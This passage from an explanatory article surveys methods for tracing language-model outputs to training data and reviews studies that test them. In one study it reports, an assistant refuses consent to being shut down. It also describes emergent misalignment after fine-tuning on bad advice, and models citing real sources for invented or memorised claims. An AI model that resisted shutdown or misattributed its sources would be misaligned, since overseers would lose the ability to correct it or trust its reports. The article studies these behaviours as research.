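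Timing also matters in language models, since pretraining comes before post-training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that influence functions cannot separate the effects of the two stages. If an investigator pools the data from both, the formula assumes that the final parameters are the best fit to all of it, but post-training may have made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues faced this problem because fine-tuned versions of their models wrote the answers. They computed the documents' gradients with the base models and ignored the curvature of the fine-tuning stage.

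*Unrolling* methods trace a change in one example's weight through each later training step to the final parameters. They don't require training to have reached a minimum, and they can treat an early document differently from a late one. But the straightforward version has to store the parameters from every step, and a large training run has a great many steps.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that reduces the resources this requires. It divides the training run into a few segments, on the assumption that the gradients and curvature keep the same statistical distribution within each. The effect of each segment then has a formula much like the influence function. The experiments needed six saved versions of the model instead of one for every step. If a segment boundary falls between pretraining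 and post-training, the method can estimate the effect of a document in either stage. The assumption of a constant distribution is least plausible where training changes the model quickly.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It reruns the training and works backwards through every step, recomputing most intermediate states so that it stores only a few at a time. In practice, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method has to repeat this for each query. For one test image and a small classifier, it took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while two approximate methods took 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries, the approximate methods need less computation, because most of their work serves all the queries at once.

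For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC only on fine-tuning, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. The method also requires *smooth* training, in which a slight change to an example's weight only slightly changes the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot measure the influence of data used in those steps.

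The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of a removal still requires the straight-line approximation. For the four numbers, with training run to the minimum, MAGIC would also predict 7.5 instead of 12.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to measure how training data influences many outputs. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure the influence on a weighted mixture of outputs. From a few well-chosen mixtures, they estimate the influence scores for each output separately. Each backward pass needs an additional forward calculation to work out how much each output contributes to the mixture. They propose two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves, so it prioritizes outputs with large scores, while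 SPELL is designed to predict the effects of removing data and treats all outputs equally. They tested both on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

### Training on the output instead

Berdoz and colleagues reverse the procedure by asking how the model's fit to its training data would change if it trained on the generated text. Starting from the finished model, they take ten steps that make the text more probable and, separately, ten steps that make it less probable. They then compute the loss on every training example under both resulting models and give the highest scores to the examples whose loss differs most.

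The method relies on the *mirrored influence hypothesis*, which says that training on an example affects an output about as much as training on the output would affect the example. The influence function gives some reason to expect this, because swapping the example and the query leaves the formula's value unchanged when *B* is a loss. With the four numbers, giving the 10 a little extra weight changes the loss on 9 at a rate of −30, and adding a 9 with that same weight changes the loss on 10 at the same rate. The symmetry may not hold for larger changes, such as the ten steps the method takes. The method also corrects for curvature only crudely, ignoring all interactions between parameters.

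Its main advantage is that each new output requires only the losses of the training examples, which take less computation than their gradients. But the software has to go through all the training data again for every output. Berdoz and colleagues tried the method on two small GPT-2-style models, trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and 2 million tokens of literature. With 5.9 trillion tokens, even the losses would take a lot of computation for a single memo. The method also takes the absolute value of each difference, so a high score doesn't show whether the example made the text more or less probable.

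### Documents that can replace each other

If two reports in the training data each state that lower speeds reduce pedestrian deaths, and either is enough for the model to learn the claim, then a model retrained without one of them still produces it. Each report therefore has a leave-one-out influence of zero, even though the model would not produce the claim if both were removed.

Influence functions have the same problem. Let *a* and *b* be the weights of the two reports, and suppose the model makes the claim with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When both weights are 1, a small change to either one doesn't change the probability, so both scores are zero. Bae and colleagues note that most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores. Here the sum is zero, but removing both reports lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

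An experimenter can find the dependence by removing the reports together and retraining the model once, but must choose which documents to group for each test. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to test individually, and an argument may depend on a much larger set, like the 10,000 planning documents behind the memo's trial period.

*Shapley values*, from game theory, divide the total effect among the documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes Data Shapley, the version for training data, as assigning each item a marginal value for prediction. To compute it, one adds the documents to an empty training set in some order, retrains after each addition, and records how much the result changes. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Whichever of the two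 reports comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a value of ½. If any one of 500 leaflets were enough to teach the model the claim, each would have a value of 1/500.

This avoids the misleading zeros but hides a different distinction. The table compares three ways in which two documents could produce the same total effect:

| How the documents work | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
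|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each contributes half | ½ | 1 | ½ |

In all three cases the Shapley values are the same. A councillor who learned that one of the reports was fraudulent would want to know which case applied. The model would have made the claim without the fraudulent report if either report was enough, but not if it needed both. She can learn this only from the effect of removing one report. Shapley values are better suited to sharing out credit, for example if a developer paid publishers for the use of their documents.

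Shapley values also require far more computation. An exact calculation involves training a separate model on each subset of the documents, which means 1,048,576 training runs for just 20 documents. Many of those subsets are tiny, and a model trained on three documents is poor evidence about one trained on billions. Researchers could reduce the computation by treating whole collections, such as all government leaflets or all newspapers, as single items, but then they could not distinguish between documents in the same collection.

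### The same data can produce different models

Training usually begins from random parameters and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The one-parameter model's final estimate, for example, was 2.75 with one order and 6.06 with another. Over all 24 possible orders, skipping the 10 lowers the final estimate by an average of 2, but the drop in individual runs ranges from 0.625 to 4.31.

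An investigator can therefore ask how removing the institute's report would change the memo on average, if the developer trained many new models by the same procedure. The investigator can also ask how removing it would have changed this particular model, if training had used the same starting parameters and the remaining documents in the same order.

Most methods estimate the average result across training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no such method can fully predict a single new run, since part of the variation between runs has nothing to do with the data. Estimating the average by experiment also takes a lot of computation. To check their method, Bae and colleagues retrained models up to 100 times for each subset of the data.

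MAGIC estimates how different training data would change a particular model's output, holding everything random about training fixed. This is the more natural question about a memo that already exists, but answering it requires the starting parameters and the exact order of the training data, which a developer may not have kept and outsiders rarely have. A developer deciding whether to include the report in the next model's training data would care more about the average effect across training runs.

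Even the average across training runs can hide a document's influence. Suppose that with the report in the training data, every run gives the memo's second sentence a probability of 30%, while without the report, half the runs give 10% and half give 50%. The average is 30% in both cases, so by that measure the report has no influence, although removing it would make the result of any single run much less predictable.

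*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. This makes it possible to look for examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. The paper also shows that influence functions arise in this framework as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This gives influence functions a justification for neural networks that the classical derivation cannot provide, though it does not guarantee accurate predictions for a model trained for a limited time.

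## What influence estimates have shown, and how well they hold up

Researchers have used these approximations to rank training documents by influence for models with billions of parameters. Some of the rankings look revealing, but retraining a model of that size to check them would cost too much. Existing checks use smaller models and training sets, and they support some uses of influence estimates much better than others.

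### Shared themes in place of shared words

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that influenced answers from models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down and asks for its consent. The assistant refuses and writes that it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its subject. One, for example, was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution.

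For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passage ranked most influential came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages share the answer's theme of wanting to go on living but little of its wording, so a text search would probably have missed them. The researchers also found that, for answers about mathematics and programming, the top passages resembled the answer more abstractly in larger models.

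They also found influence was spread over many passages. A few scored much higher than the rest, but no small group accounted for a typical answer, which suggests the models were not reproducing a few memorised sources.

A passage scored highly only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, which suggests a weakness in the models or in the method. For example, if a prompt ends with "lower speeds" and the model continues "reduce deaths", a report that mentions the deaths before the speeds would score close to zero, although a human reader would learn the same thing from either order.

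Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, the substitute quantity described earlier, but did not test how well that function predicts the result of retraining. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also computed influence for the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the answer about being shut down, so the assistant's refusal may be due more to its fine-tuning than to any novel.

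### Recalling facts and following procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the same approximation to compare how models recall facts with how they work out answers. They gave each of their two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or *x* in a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their estimated effect on the probability of each complete answer.

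With help from another model, the researchers searched the top 500 documents for each question (the top 0.01%) for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, and for 30% and 0% with the larger of the two models studied. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower figure on those questions.

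When searching for answers to the reasoning questions, the researchers counted an answer as found even if its steps were split across documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They also checked whether such steps existed elsewhere in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500.

The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for computing a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared at the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected from its share of the data.

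A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. The researchers suspected that the reasoning questions might be correlated only because they looked alike, so they repeated the experiment with questions that looked the same but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They attribute most of the correlation between the reasoning questions to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

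Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned by applying procedures learned from documents containing similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents missing from their sample, which was a small part of the training data. They think this unlikely because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant, and because subtracting small numbers should hardly require rare documents. This is a good reply for arithmetic, but it would be weaker for an unusual argument.

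Retraining supports the method only indirectly. When the researchers retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without high-influence fine-tuning examples, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they left out random ones. They could not run this test on pretraining documents.

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) also studied fine-tuning data. They estimated that hard mathematics problems had more influence than easy ones on correct answers in both mathematics and programming, while easy programming tasks had more influence than hard ones on programming. They therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, then trained the model again. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. AIME24 has only 30 problems,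 so the doubling amounts to about three more correct answers.

### From slopes to speed limits

If a policy argument works like a slope calculation, the documents that most influenced its reasoning need not be about its subject. A memo that recommends smoke alarms because the lives saved justify the cost follows much the same procedure as the speed-limit memo. It might influence the step from fewer injuries to a lower limit more than a road-safety report does. The sentence "Research shows that lower speeds reduce deaths" is closer to a factual answer, so the documents that influenced it might more often state the claim. An investigator would then have to trace these two parts of the speed-limit memo separately, because a single score for the whole text would combine their influences.

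The analogy may not hold. Texts about slopes all give the same procedure, but texts about public policy take different approaches. Some compare costs and benefits, some treat a right to safety as overriding, and some defer to residents. A document's influence on one safety memo might therefore be a poor guide to its influence on the next. Ruis and colleagues also chose types of question that the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and there is no comparable score for a recommendation on speed limits. They leave other forms of reasoning, such as inductive reasoning, to future work.

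This design could be adapted to arguments. An experimenter could ask a model for twenty memos that weigh safety against convenience, on subjects from smoke alarms to swimming pools, and twenty texts on the same subjects that recommend nothing. If the same documents influenced most of the memos but not the neutral texts, that would be evidence of a shared way of arguing, provided the influence estimates were right.

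### Testing the methods against known sources

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also give a more fundamental reason, which better approximations of the curvature would not address: a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour.

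To find out what the methods get right, one needs outputs whose sources are known. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, created them in three steps:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed the sentences with that property from the training data.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those items, the removed sentences must have mattered.
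3. They checked whether influence methods, applied to the first model, gave the highest scores to sentences with the property.

Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They measured precision, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property. For comparison, they applied BM25, a keyword ranking method, in the same way.

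| Property | Example | Highest precision of the influence methods (%) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86 | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51 | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51 | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30 | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France | 35 | Lower |
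| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France | 26 | Lower |

These figures are far better than chance, since ten sentences drawn at random from the five million or more that the researchers searched would seldom include one stating a given fact. But for most properties, at least half of the sentences ranked most influential lacked the property.

BM25's perfect score for reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one keyword score from the other probably leaves little except a search for the right pronoun. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out "Paris", so BM25 ranks any sentence that mentions France as highly as one that mentions both Paris and France. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 did much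 better on facts. Its lower score with subtraction therefore does not contradict Chang and colleagues, who found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact.

The subtraction also helps explain a generated text. For reflexives and for words that need a negation, measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant examples. For the memo, comparing "30" with "40" as described earlier would remove much of the influence that examples have merely because they are about traffic.

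### Are the other sentences mistakes?

Many of the top sentences without the target property had something related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links a boy with a masculine pronoun. For the Wikipedia model's facts, 66% of one method's top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers trace the fragments to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

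Some of these sentences may have influenced the model. To delete a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both names, as well as sentences that contained only one of them if that name was uncommon. Removing both groups together made the model lose the fact. The precision figures still count every sentence with a single name as a miss, so 26% may understate how often the method found text that mattered. The experiment cannot show by how much, because the researchers did not retrain the model without the sentences that ranked highest.

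Either way, a reader who asks for the most influential sentences behind a factual claim will mostly get sentences that do not state it.

The test used small models with GPT-2's architecture, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, with one training run for each amount of data. How the results would change with size is hard to predict. For reflexives, precision was significantly higher in the models trained on less text. If larger models learn from more abstract resemblances, as Grosse and colleagues suggest, the share of top-ranked sentences with an exact grammatical property could fall even if the influence estimates improved.

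The experiment also compared three approximations. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. A method related to EK-FAC was best on grammar, and TrackStar was slightly better on facts.

### Bad advice as a test case

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. It is a good test case for influence estimates because the training set is small enough to change and retrain on many times, and the resulting behaviour is broad and does not appear in any single example.

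In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, each on 5,900 examples from collections of wrong or unsafe advice about careers, cars and education. They asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model as a judge to rate the answers. Before this training, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned with human values. After training on the career advice, it rated about 45% as misaligned.

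To estimate each example's contribution, the researchers needed a measure of misalignment that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer by how far its rating was above or below that question's average. The measure therefore contrasts better answers with worse ones and cancels out what all ten have in common, such as being in English. This comes much closer to measuring whether the model gives bad advice than the loss on a single answer would.

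They then removed a fifth of the career examples, which were all bad advice, retrained, and averaged the results over 12 training runs. Removing random examples barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained only on selected examples. With 5% of the data, about 300 examples, the rate could be as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which examples they chose. They also sorted the data by score, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The rate tended to fall from the most influential group to the least, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking as well as at its ends.

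How harmful an example looks evidently does not fully explain its influence on misalignment. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was less effective than influence scores at choosing which career examples to remove. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than influence scores did, yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

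To find out what made some examples influential, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings had less effect than selecting it by influence. They say they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic is responsible.

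Influence also differed from model to model. The researchers compared models' rankings of the examples using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For two training runs of the same model, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. For different models, it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on the car advice and sometimes negative on the other two collections. Rankings were not noticeably more similar between models from the same family. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using Olmo's own.

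In these experiments, models that behaved similarly after training on the same data had not necessarily learned that behaviour from the same examples. This matters to anyone who wants to explain the output of a commercial model. Outsiders cannot compute its gradients, and influence computed on an open model that gives similar answers may not identify the examples behind the commercial model's output.

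### Influence on a concept

The measure in the bad-advice study depends on a judge's ratings. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use the model's own activations instead. They choose a direction in those activations that stands for a concept, such as malice, and measure how far the activations point in that direction as the model processes a test text. They use this number in place of the loss and leave the rest of the influence calculation the same. The scores then estimate how much each training example strengthens the concept in the model, and they depend less on the exact wording of one answer.

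One test text, a violent answer to a question about revenge, also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. When they used the direction for malice instead, the top topics were oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

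Kowal and colleagues also compared the methods by retraining models. They mixed harmless and harmful examples in equal parts, removed examples by influence score, and had a judge rate the "evilness" of the retrained models from 0 to 100. They report that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. On insecure code, the model trained on all the examples had an evilness rating of about 1, and the model trained on a small selection of examples with high influence scores had a rating about ten times as high.

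A much simpler method was often nearly as good. It measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with almost 20 minutes for Concept Influence. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples looked nothing like the test questions, as with faulty solutions to school mathematics problems.

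But on real post-training data, the simple filter gave the best result. The researchers trained a base model on conversations that volunteers wrote for an open assistant project. Its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its evilness score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained the base model on only the 5% of conversations that the filter ranked as safest, it still reached 67 for following instructions, with an evilness score of 0.8. The filter doesn't estimate what would happen without a given example, so success at cleaning a dataset is not by itself evidence that a method measures influence.

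Concept Influence is appealing for studying arguments because the concept need not appear in the text. If a direction in the model's activations represented the memo's unstated priority of safety over travel time, the method could rank the documents that strengthened it. But it would produce a ranking for any direction the investigator chose, including one that had no effect on the memo, so she would first need evidence from the model's internals that the recommendation depended on that direction.

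### Where a component of the model came from

Influence scores can also be calculated for one part of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of *induction heads*, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input. If the text contains "Harry Smith" and later "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely to follow. The researchers replaced the loss with a measure of how well a head does this, and considered only that head's parameters.

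Chen, Luo and Pan worked with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, small enough to retrain through the period when these heads form. Leaving out the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating those passages sped it up. Leaving out or repeating random passages had no such effect. Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits. Chen, Luo and Pan may have succeeded because they examined a particular component while it was developing.

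The influential passages included LaTeX (typesetting) and XML (structured data) markup, database records and strings of repeated nonsense. That makes sense, since attention heads that continue patterns can learn from any repetitive text, whatever its meaning. Artificial examples built from the same patterns also strengthened these heads, by about 10% to 16% compared with ordinary training.

The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence, but models trained without the influential passages eventually formed heads about as strong as those in the other models. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the passages during part of the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the training text as a whole, and that the influential passages mainly determine how quickly the heads appear.

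The speed-limit memo may well rely on an induction head, for example to repeat the name of a street from the clerk's request. A complete account of the memo's origins could then include XML files. That might help a developer, but it would not help the councillor decide whether to lower the speed limit. The finding also covers only the head's own parameters. Training text can change a head's behaviour indirectly by changing the components that feed into it, and the method does not count those effects.

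### Steering training or explaining an answer

Most of the successful checks in this field change the training data and measure what happens to the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which reports no new experiments, argues that attribution should be used to guide such changes. A ranking of documents applies to one training run, but if researchers can work out which property made certain documents useful, they can test that property on other data and then select by it without computing influence again.

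A study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) examined toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had scored highly because of common function words or a few odd tokens. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised only the 2% of tokens that mattered most, held-out toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. The data did contain the cause of the toxic output, but a list of influential documents would have been a poor explanation of it.

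Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that an attribution study might answer:

| Question | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the documents, with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the property identified |
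| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does a change to the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation behind the change was right |
| How do the data shape the computation? | A separately tested account that links data, internals and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

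They also say that their position would be refuted if criteria derived from attribution did not beat data selection methods that need less computation. The comparison must use new collections of text and the same total computation for each approach, including the computation used to find the criteria. The simple filter's success on the assistant conversations suggests that this test will be hard to pass.

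This standard makes sense for developers, because they can measure whether the next model improves. But a councillor reading a memo wants to know what that text depended on, whether or not the answer would improve another model. Documents that taught the model about road safety may be useless for further training because it has already learned from them.

Success at steering also does not show that a method can explain a single output. Filtering compares large groups, in which errors in individual scores tend to cancel out. Suppose each example's score is its true influence plus random error three times as large, and both follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring fifth of the bad-advice examples would still have more influence on average than the rest, by more than half of the typical spread in influence between examples, and removing them would change the model's behaviour. But an investigator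 who used the scores to decide which of two randomly chosen documents had more influence would be wrong about 40% of the time.

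## What models say they relied on, and what their internals show

Estimating influence requires a model's parameters and training data, and the clerk who requested the speed-limit memo has neither. But the clerk can send one more message asking the model what the memo relies on. The model may attach citations, write out its reasoning before it answers, or state what it relied on. The model generates all of these, just as it generated the memo, so someone has to check them against independent evidence, for example by changing a passage in the prompt and running the model again.

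### Citations that exist, support and explain

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier measurements of models that cited from memory. The rate of invented references was 86% in one study and as high as 91.4% in another. Among the few real references, 24% to 46% were misattributed. These measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to current systems, many of which search before they answer.

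A system that can cite only documents it has fetched can still attach a real source to an invented claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives examples from "deep research" systems, in which one model coordinates others that search and write notes. In one case, a searching model invented a procedure for scheduling cloud computing capacity, including the commands to type, and cited a real page of official documentation that did not contain those commands. In another, unsupported statistics passed word for word from a searching model's notes into the final report, along with their citation to a real document about pension funds. The report matched the notes, so the error was visible only to someone who compared the notes with the document.

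Even a citation that supports its claim may misrepresent where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a fetched page that says so. If the model took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. If it answered from memory and then found a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call *post-rationalization*. The text is the same either way. Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful.

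To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that a model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents, where the bare phrase proved nothing. When they asked the questions again, the model, Command R+, cited 12% of the altered documents if they were random, 57% if they were relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if it had previously cited them for something else. The 57% is the share of one kind of altered document that attracted a citation, not the share of all the model's citations that are unfaithful. The experiment shows that a matching phrase can be enough to attract a citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

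### Changing a fact in the cited passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the origin of the answer more directly. They find a number, usually a year, that appears both in a model's answer and in the passages it received. They replace that number with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it took the number from the passages. If it repeats the original, they conclude that it answered from memory. They discard cases where the answer contains neither number.

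For the speed-limit memo, an experimenter could change "40% fewer deaths" to "15% fewer deaths" in a fetched review. If the new memo still reported 40%, that figure would not have come from the edited review.

Abbas and colleagues tried this on 800 factual questions with six open models. The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 187 of the 199 claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same proportion as for claims taken from the passages, so readers could not have told the two apart by looking for missing citations.

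How often a model answers from memory depends on how far the new number is from the true one. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model did so in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may use a passage when it looks plausible and override it when it looks absurd, so a model that resists an edit may still have relied on the original passage. An early version of the test also roughly doubled the measured rates because it left the true number in some passages' titles, where the model could still read it.

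In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false number, gave the number it had learned in training, and said the source seemed wrong. This response was more useful than either answer the test was designed to detect. Counting these responses as coming from the passages gives the 13.3% rate, and leaving them out would raise it to 20%.

A common way to check citations is to have another model judge whether the cited passage implies the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks were no better than guessing at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the memorised number usually matches the one in the passage, but it fits their experiment less well because they had removed the true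 number from every passage. None of the 35 claims that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model made from memory cited a passage containing the claimed number, yet the checker gave these claims a higher average score for support than the others. The checker in this experiment was also bad at noticing a changed number.

The best detection methods compared the probability distribution at the disputed number with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, they ranked the pair correctly about 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. But this comparison mostly measures whether the model could have produced the number without the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could do so for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them. At best, only 45% of the claims a detector flagged as coming from memory actually did.

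### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. In this case, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop.

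An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document. When the name appears again in the question, the model's activations there seem to mark it as one that has already appeared in the document. The question is worded the same in both runs, yet replacing the activations at that one word could restore or break the citation. Components in the middle and later layers then contribute to the decision. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, though no single component could produce much of it alone.

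The model's activations at the answer word were not among the strongest causes of the citation. One would expect them to be if citing depended on having used the document to construct the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel with answering and relies on cues such as a matching name.

The researchers could also control the process. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that need several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The study covers one model and mostly single facts, and activation patching identifies important components without establishing how they connect. But it illustrates what post-rationalization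 could look like. For example, a memo might cite the transport agency's review because the review and the request both mention residential streets.

### Teaching a model to name its training documents

All of these experiments concern documents that the system fetched. For claims learned in training, a developer can try to teach the model the names of its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this in two stages:

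1. They gave every document an identifier, inserted it into the text, and continued the model's pretraining, so that the model would learn each document's facts together with its identifier.
2. They trained the model on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of a supporting document. These questions covered only half of the documents.

The collection consisted of 100,000 short documents about invented people, with statements such as where someone studied or worked. The identifiers combined the first letters of the people's last names, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". After the model had practised on half of the documents, the researchers asked about the other half, so it had to connect facts with identifiers without practice on those documents.

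Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly, apparently because the model learned to associate it with the whole document instead of each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. A model with 1.1 billion parameters then answered 88.8% of questions correctly and named the right document first for 47.3% of those. But the repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative with less overhead was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before naming it. Both methods also required showing the model each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

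The test was also favourable because each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the reshuffled copies, so a document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. In ordinary training data, many documents may state the same fact, and the one a model cites may not have influenced its answer.

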